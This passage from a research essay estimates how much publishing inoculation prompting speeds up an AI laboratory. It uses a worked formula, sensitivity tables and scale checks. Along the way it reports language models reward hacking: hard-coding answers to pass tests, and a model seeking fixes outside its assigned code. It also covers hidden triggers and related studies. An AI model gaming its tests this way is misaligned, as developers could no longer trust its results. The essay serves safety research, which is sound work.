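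The argument is also weaker if the finding concerns honest reporting or persistence, which matter in nearly every long task, or if it lets a developer keep flawed training data. Research on a dangerous tendency can even help someone strengthen that tendency. One participant in the H3 discussion worried that studies of when models show situational awareness (an understanding of their own circumstances) would help others train models to have more of it.

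Ease of adoption is another reason for doubt. To use H3, a laboratory would have had to pretrain a new model and trust that results from small experiments would hold at a much larger scale, whereas it can often test a disposition finding on a model it already has. As an invented example, suppose an architecture result has a 1% chance of adoption, would speed up progress by 5%, and would otherwise take a laboratory 12 months to find. Suppose a disposition finding has a 50% chance of adoption, would speed up progress by 0.3%, and would otherwise take four months to find. For a laboratory that has neither result, the expected uplift is 0.006 months in both cases, or a little over four hours. A disposition finding can therefore match an architecture result in expected uplift despite a much smaller gain. The risks still differ, because adopting the architecture result would speed the laboratory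 up by about 18 days, and adopting the disposition finding by less than nine hours.

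## One estimate worked through

We apply the formula to inoculation prompting as of October 2025, when the two papers came out. The estimate is for one leading laboratory other than Anthropic, which had little to learn from a paper its own staff had helped write. Every input is illustrative. The low and high cases set all four inputs to roughly the most extreme values a reasonable person might choose, making the uplift small in the low case and large in the high case.

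| Input | Low case | Central case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the laboratory already has the result | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Mostly a guess |
| τ, rediscovery delay | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months | Two discoveries in about eight months |
| q, chance that it changes a training decision | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Later adoption by Anthropic |
| g, gain in the rate of progress | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | A guess, loosely tied to small experiments |
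| U, uplift | About 1 minute | 3.5 hours | 12 days | |

In the central case,

U = (1 − 0.6) × 4 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0048 months,

which is about 0.15 days, or three and a half hours of the laboratory's usual progress.

That figure averages an 88% chance that the laboratory gains nothing and a 12% chance (0.4 × 0.3) that it both lacks the result and acts on it. In the second case, it gains 1% for four months, or about 29 hours.

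### Where the inputs come from

Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had tested the method by October 2025, so p is a guess. It could be high because the emergent misalignment paper had pointed towards the idea eight months earlier, and because news of a method spreads before the paper is published. Buck says that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. But he also thinks the frontier companies have had few secrets in common, which is a reason to set p lower. OpenAI's post on alignment midtraining mentions inoculation prompting in passing, so some of its researchers knew of the method by March 2026, but they could have learned of it from the papers.

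The four-month delay comes from treating the two papers as independent discoveries over eight months. A two-month delay would be reasonable for a laboratory with a team already working on reward hacking, and a twelve-month delay for a laboratory where nobody was likely to think of asking a model to cheat.

The best evidence on q appeared after publication. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it used inoculation prompting in its "highest-risk settings", along with tools that alert researchers when a training prompt and its scoring seem mismatched. A footnote mentions reinforcement learning environments in which the model solved mathematics problems under an inoculation prompt. So a frontier developer found the method usable in production within about four months of the papers. But Anthropic had a head start and in-house experts, so q should be lower for a laboratory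 that had only the papers.

Such a laboratory would also have seen two practical difficulties in the online discussion of the papers. One reader suggested a single prompt telling the model to get reward by any means possible, but Wichers and colleagues had found that general instructions like this worked less well than specific ones. Writing specific prompts would be more work for a developer with thousands of different environments. The second difficulty was that the two groups had conflicting results on mixed data. Wichers and colleagues got better code even when half of the training solutions were honest, while Tan's group found that a prompt describing only half of its data gave much weaker protection against a hidden trigger. Models in real environments cheat on only some attempts, so a developer would need to know which result applied to its own data.

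The estimate of g has the least support. In the earlier conversion from compute, a g of 1% corresponded to a method that improves the laboratory's models as much as 14% more training compute would. Under the same assumptions, a g of 5% requires saving 12.5% of the laboratory's total compute. Training uses only a fifth of that total, so the method would have to cut training compute by 62.5%, which is equivalent to training with about 2.7 times as much compute. Adding a sentence to some training prompts seems unlikely to produce a gain that large across everything the laboratory wants from its models.

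There is now some evidence from larger models, but it isn't conclusive. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* repeated the Python experiment with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. After ordinary training on the cheating solutions, the model hard-coded its answers on 96% of new problems. With an inoculation prompt and some clean examples added to the training, it did so on 5% and wrote correct code on 65%. The clean examples may account for part of that improvement. To estimate g, the developer would also need to compare the inoculated model with one that never saw the flawed data.

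### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at their central values, shows how much the answer depends on each.

| Input changed | Uplift at its low-case value | Uplift at its high-case value | Size of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 53 minutes | 7 hours | 8-fold |
| τ | 1.8 hours | 10.5 hours | 6-fold |
| q | 1.2 hours | 9.3 hours | 8-fold |
| g | 21 minutes | 17.5 hours | 50-fold |

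The gain g affects the estimate most. Two people who agree about p, τ and q can still disagree fifty-fold about the uplift, while a disagreement about whether the laboratories already know the result changes it at most eight-fold. People argue about p far more often than about g, perhaps because they can form an opinion on p without training a model.

The table also leaves out negative values of g, even though inoculation lowered performance on some of the original tests. If the net effect on a laboratory were a loss of 1%, the central estimate would be minus three and a half hours.

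### Why the extreme cases are too extreme

The high case is 19,200 times the low case because the four ranges multiply (8 × 6 × 8 × 50). Each extreme value may be defensible by itself, but all four are very unlikely to occur together. If each input has a one-in-twenty chance of being at least as favourable to uplift as its high-case value, and the inputs are independent, the chance that all four are that favourable is one in 160,000.

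To get a more reasonable range, we can treat each input's range as a 90% interval and assume a lognormal distribution, in which an input is as likely to be twice its middle value as half of it. When independent quantities of this kind multiply, the squares of their logarithmic ranges add up:

(ln 8)² + (ln 6)² + (ln 8)² + (ln 50)² ≈ 27.2

The square root of 27.2 is about 5.2, so the 90% interval for the uplift spans a factor of e^5.2, or about 180, from nine minutes to 27 hours. The median is two hours, which is below the central case because the central inputs are not exactly in the middle of their ranges. Knowing p exactly would only narrow the interval to a factor of about 120, but narrowing g from a fifty-fold range to a tenfold one would reduce it to about 63.

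The inputs aren't independent, however. A high g tends to come with a high q, which widens the range, but also with a high p and a short τ, which narrow it. The next table assumes a correlation of magnitude 0.5 between the logarithms in each of these pairs, which is another guess.

| Assumption about a larger benefit | 90% range of uplift | Chance of more than a day |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the other inputs | 9 minutes to 27 hours | 6% |
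| Makes adoption more likely | 6 minutes to 39 hours | 9% |
| Makes earlier discovery more likely | 21 minutes to 11 hours | 1% |
| Makes both more likely | 13 minutes to 19 hours | 3% |

These relationships make the high case look particularly unlikely. It requires a technique that would speed up a laboratory's progress by 5%, that the laboratory would be eager to use once it saw the paper, but that it would otherwise have taken another year to find. This could happen with a very counterintuitive idea, and inoculation prompting is more counterintuitive than most. An estimate for a typical finding shouldn't combine a 5% gain with a twelve-month delay.

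Dependence affects the average as well as the range. Suppose there is a 20% chance that inoculation prompting is very useful, with a g of 4.2%, and an 80% chance that it is barely useful, with a g of 0.2%. The other inputs depend on which of these is true:

| | Very useful | Barely useful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.6 |
| τ | 2 months | 4.5 months | 4 months |
| q | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
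| g | 4.2% | 0.2% | 1% |

The averages equal the central inputs, but the expected uplift is 1.4 hours instead of 3.5 because the laboratory has probably already found the method if it is very useful. Learning that a laboratory still lacks the method therefore lowers the chance that the method is very useful from 20% to 5%.

People often handle uncertainty with the Monte Carlo method, drawing random values for each input and repeating the calculation many times. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) warns that this gives unreliable probabilities for extreme events when the analyst doesn't know how the inputs depend on one another. In its example, a million draws put the chance of a bad outcome at about 1 in 4,000, but the real risk could be considerably higher. More draws make the answer more precise but don't correct the assumptions. The 1% and 9% in the table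 of correlations come from the same four ranges, so an estimate of the chance of a large uplift should include its assumption about dependence.

### When a few findings have large effects

The average uplift of a group of findings can be much higher than the uplift of a typical one. If 90 of 100 published findings have an uplift of one hour each, nine have ten hours each, and one has 1,000 hours (about six weeks), the median is one hour and the average is 11.8 hours. Without the one large finding, the average falls to 1.8 hours.

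Multiplying uncertain factors produces this pattern even when no single factor is extreme. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) is about why we see no sign of other civilisations when there are so many stars. In a simplified example, life and intelligence require nine steps, each with a probability of 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. If each probability could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average product is still one in a billion. But half the time the product is below about one in 11 billion, because a few low factors can make it tiny. In this example, an analyst who used only the point estimates would underestimate the chance of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

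The uplift calculation has fewer factors, so the difference between its median and its average is smaller. With independent lognormal inputs, the median is two hours and the average is about seven. If the central inputs are averages of independent quantities, their product is the average uplift. But people usually guess the value they consider most typical, and the product of such guesses is likely to be lower than the average.

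The median is the useful figure for a researcher who wants to know what one ordinary paper will probably do. A funder supporting a hundred papers has more use for the average, since one or two of them may account for most of the total spillover. Inoculation prompting is a natural example because other researchers took it up and a frontier developer used it. For the same reasons, it isn't a random draw from such papers, and its uplift is probably above the median for disposition findings.

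### Checking the scale

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT sped up AI by one to four weeks. The central estimate for inoculation prompting is between a fiftieth and a two-hundredth of that, which seems a sensible order of magnitude for an easily applied training technique compared with the most successful AI product of its time. The high case of 12 days falls inside Christiano's range. It implies that two papers about training prompts did as much for a laboratory as the release of ChatGPT did for the field, which would need explaining. The high case also exceeds the few days that Christiano attributed to four years of his own work.

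His figures measure how much sooner powerful AI will arrive, while U measures progress at one laboratory, so the quantities aren't quite the same. Both also depend heavily on judgement, and people who expect any single contribution to be small will get small numbers from either method. Comparing the two can reveal an error of a factor of a hundred, but agreement between them doesn't validate the estimate.

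Another check is to count how many such findings would add up to a year of progress. At 0.0048 months each, it would take 2,500. In the high case, where each finding has an uplift of about 12 days, it would take only 31, and safety researchers publish many more papers than that in a year. A few papers might have an uplift that large, but it can't be typical unless papers account for most of what a leading laboratory achieves.

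### If only a lagging laboratory learns from it

Suppose all the leading laboratories already had the method in October 2025, and the papers reached only a developer about a year behind them. The direct uplift at the frontier is then zero. For the lagging developer, we might set p to 0.1 and τ to eight months, assuming the leaders would have kept the method to themselves. With q and g unchanged, the developer's uplift is 0.0216 months, or about 16 hours. That is more than four times the central estimate, but it closes only 0.2% of a twelve-month gap.

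A long delay is plausible for such a developer. Buck notes that companies releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, have probably trained them extensively on the outputs of stronger models. Their models may therefore look closer to the frontier than their own training methods are.

But these developers have other ways to deal with cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a model that was supposed to repair software but instead looked for existing fixes outside the copy of the code it had been given. Xiaomi used midtraining data to discourage this. It also had a separate AI agent attack the training environments, closed the loopholes the agent found, and repeated this until the agent could find no more. A developer that can fix its environments this way has less reason to keep flawed ones and inoculate against them. If that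 lowers q from 0.3 to 0.1, the uplift falls to about five hours.

### If it leads to further research

The basic formula leaves out improvements that other researchers make to a published method. Suppose a year of such work would raise the gain from 1% to 2%. If the two groups had withheld their papers and someone else had published the idea four months later, the improved version would also have arrived four months later. The additional uplift is

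4 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.012 months,

or about nine hours. The factor 1 − p is missing because a laboratory that already had the original method can still learn from other people's improvements. Even Anthropic could gain this way. For the laboratory in the central case, the total uplift rises from 3.5 hours to about 12. If nobody else would have published the idea for a year, the additional part alone would be about 26 hours.

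The follow-on research so far gives little reason to expect the gain in capability to double. Much of it tries to stop users from bringing back the unwanted behaviour by typing something like the inoculation prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* replaces the prompt with a specially trained token that the developer removes before release. In one test, researchers trained a Qwen model on reckless advice about extreme sports, using an English inoculation prompt and some clean examples. When they later gave it the English prompt, 32% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.1% when they had used the special token in training instead. That is a substantial safety improvement, but the same change left the rate of correct code in the Python experiment almost unchanged, at 65%. The new method also failed on sycophancy and harassment.

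*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies a similar idea at an earlier stage of training. This reduced misaligned answers from 49% to 21% after training on risky advice, but ordinary inoculation prompting still did better on questions of the same kind. Research like this may raise q by making the method safer to use, but it doesn't yet provide the second percentage point of g.

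### If it fails in production

Alignment midtraining looked promising on small models, but made no significant overall difference in tasks where OpenAI's larger models could take actions. Inoculation prompting could fail in a similar way at a laboratory whose training differs from Anthropic's. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a study in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's experience is more encouraging. The company reports that it greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning for Claude Opus 4.6, yet behaviour related to reward hacking was not significantly more common than in earlier models, except when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic was also using many other measures against reward hacking, so the report doesn't show how much inoculation contributed.

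If the method fails, g and the uplift are both zero, except for the time lost to testing it. Suppose testing slows the laboratory by 0.5% for one month. Given the 12% chance that the laboratory lacks the result and acts on it, the expected loss is 0.0006 months, or about 26 minutes. Even this loss may not be a lasting effect of publication, because a laboratory that would have had the same idea four months later would have lost the same time then. If the method is as likely to fail as to succeed, the central estimate falls by half, to about an hour and three quarters, ignoring the time lost to testing.
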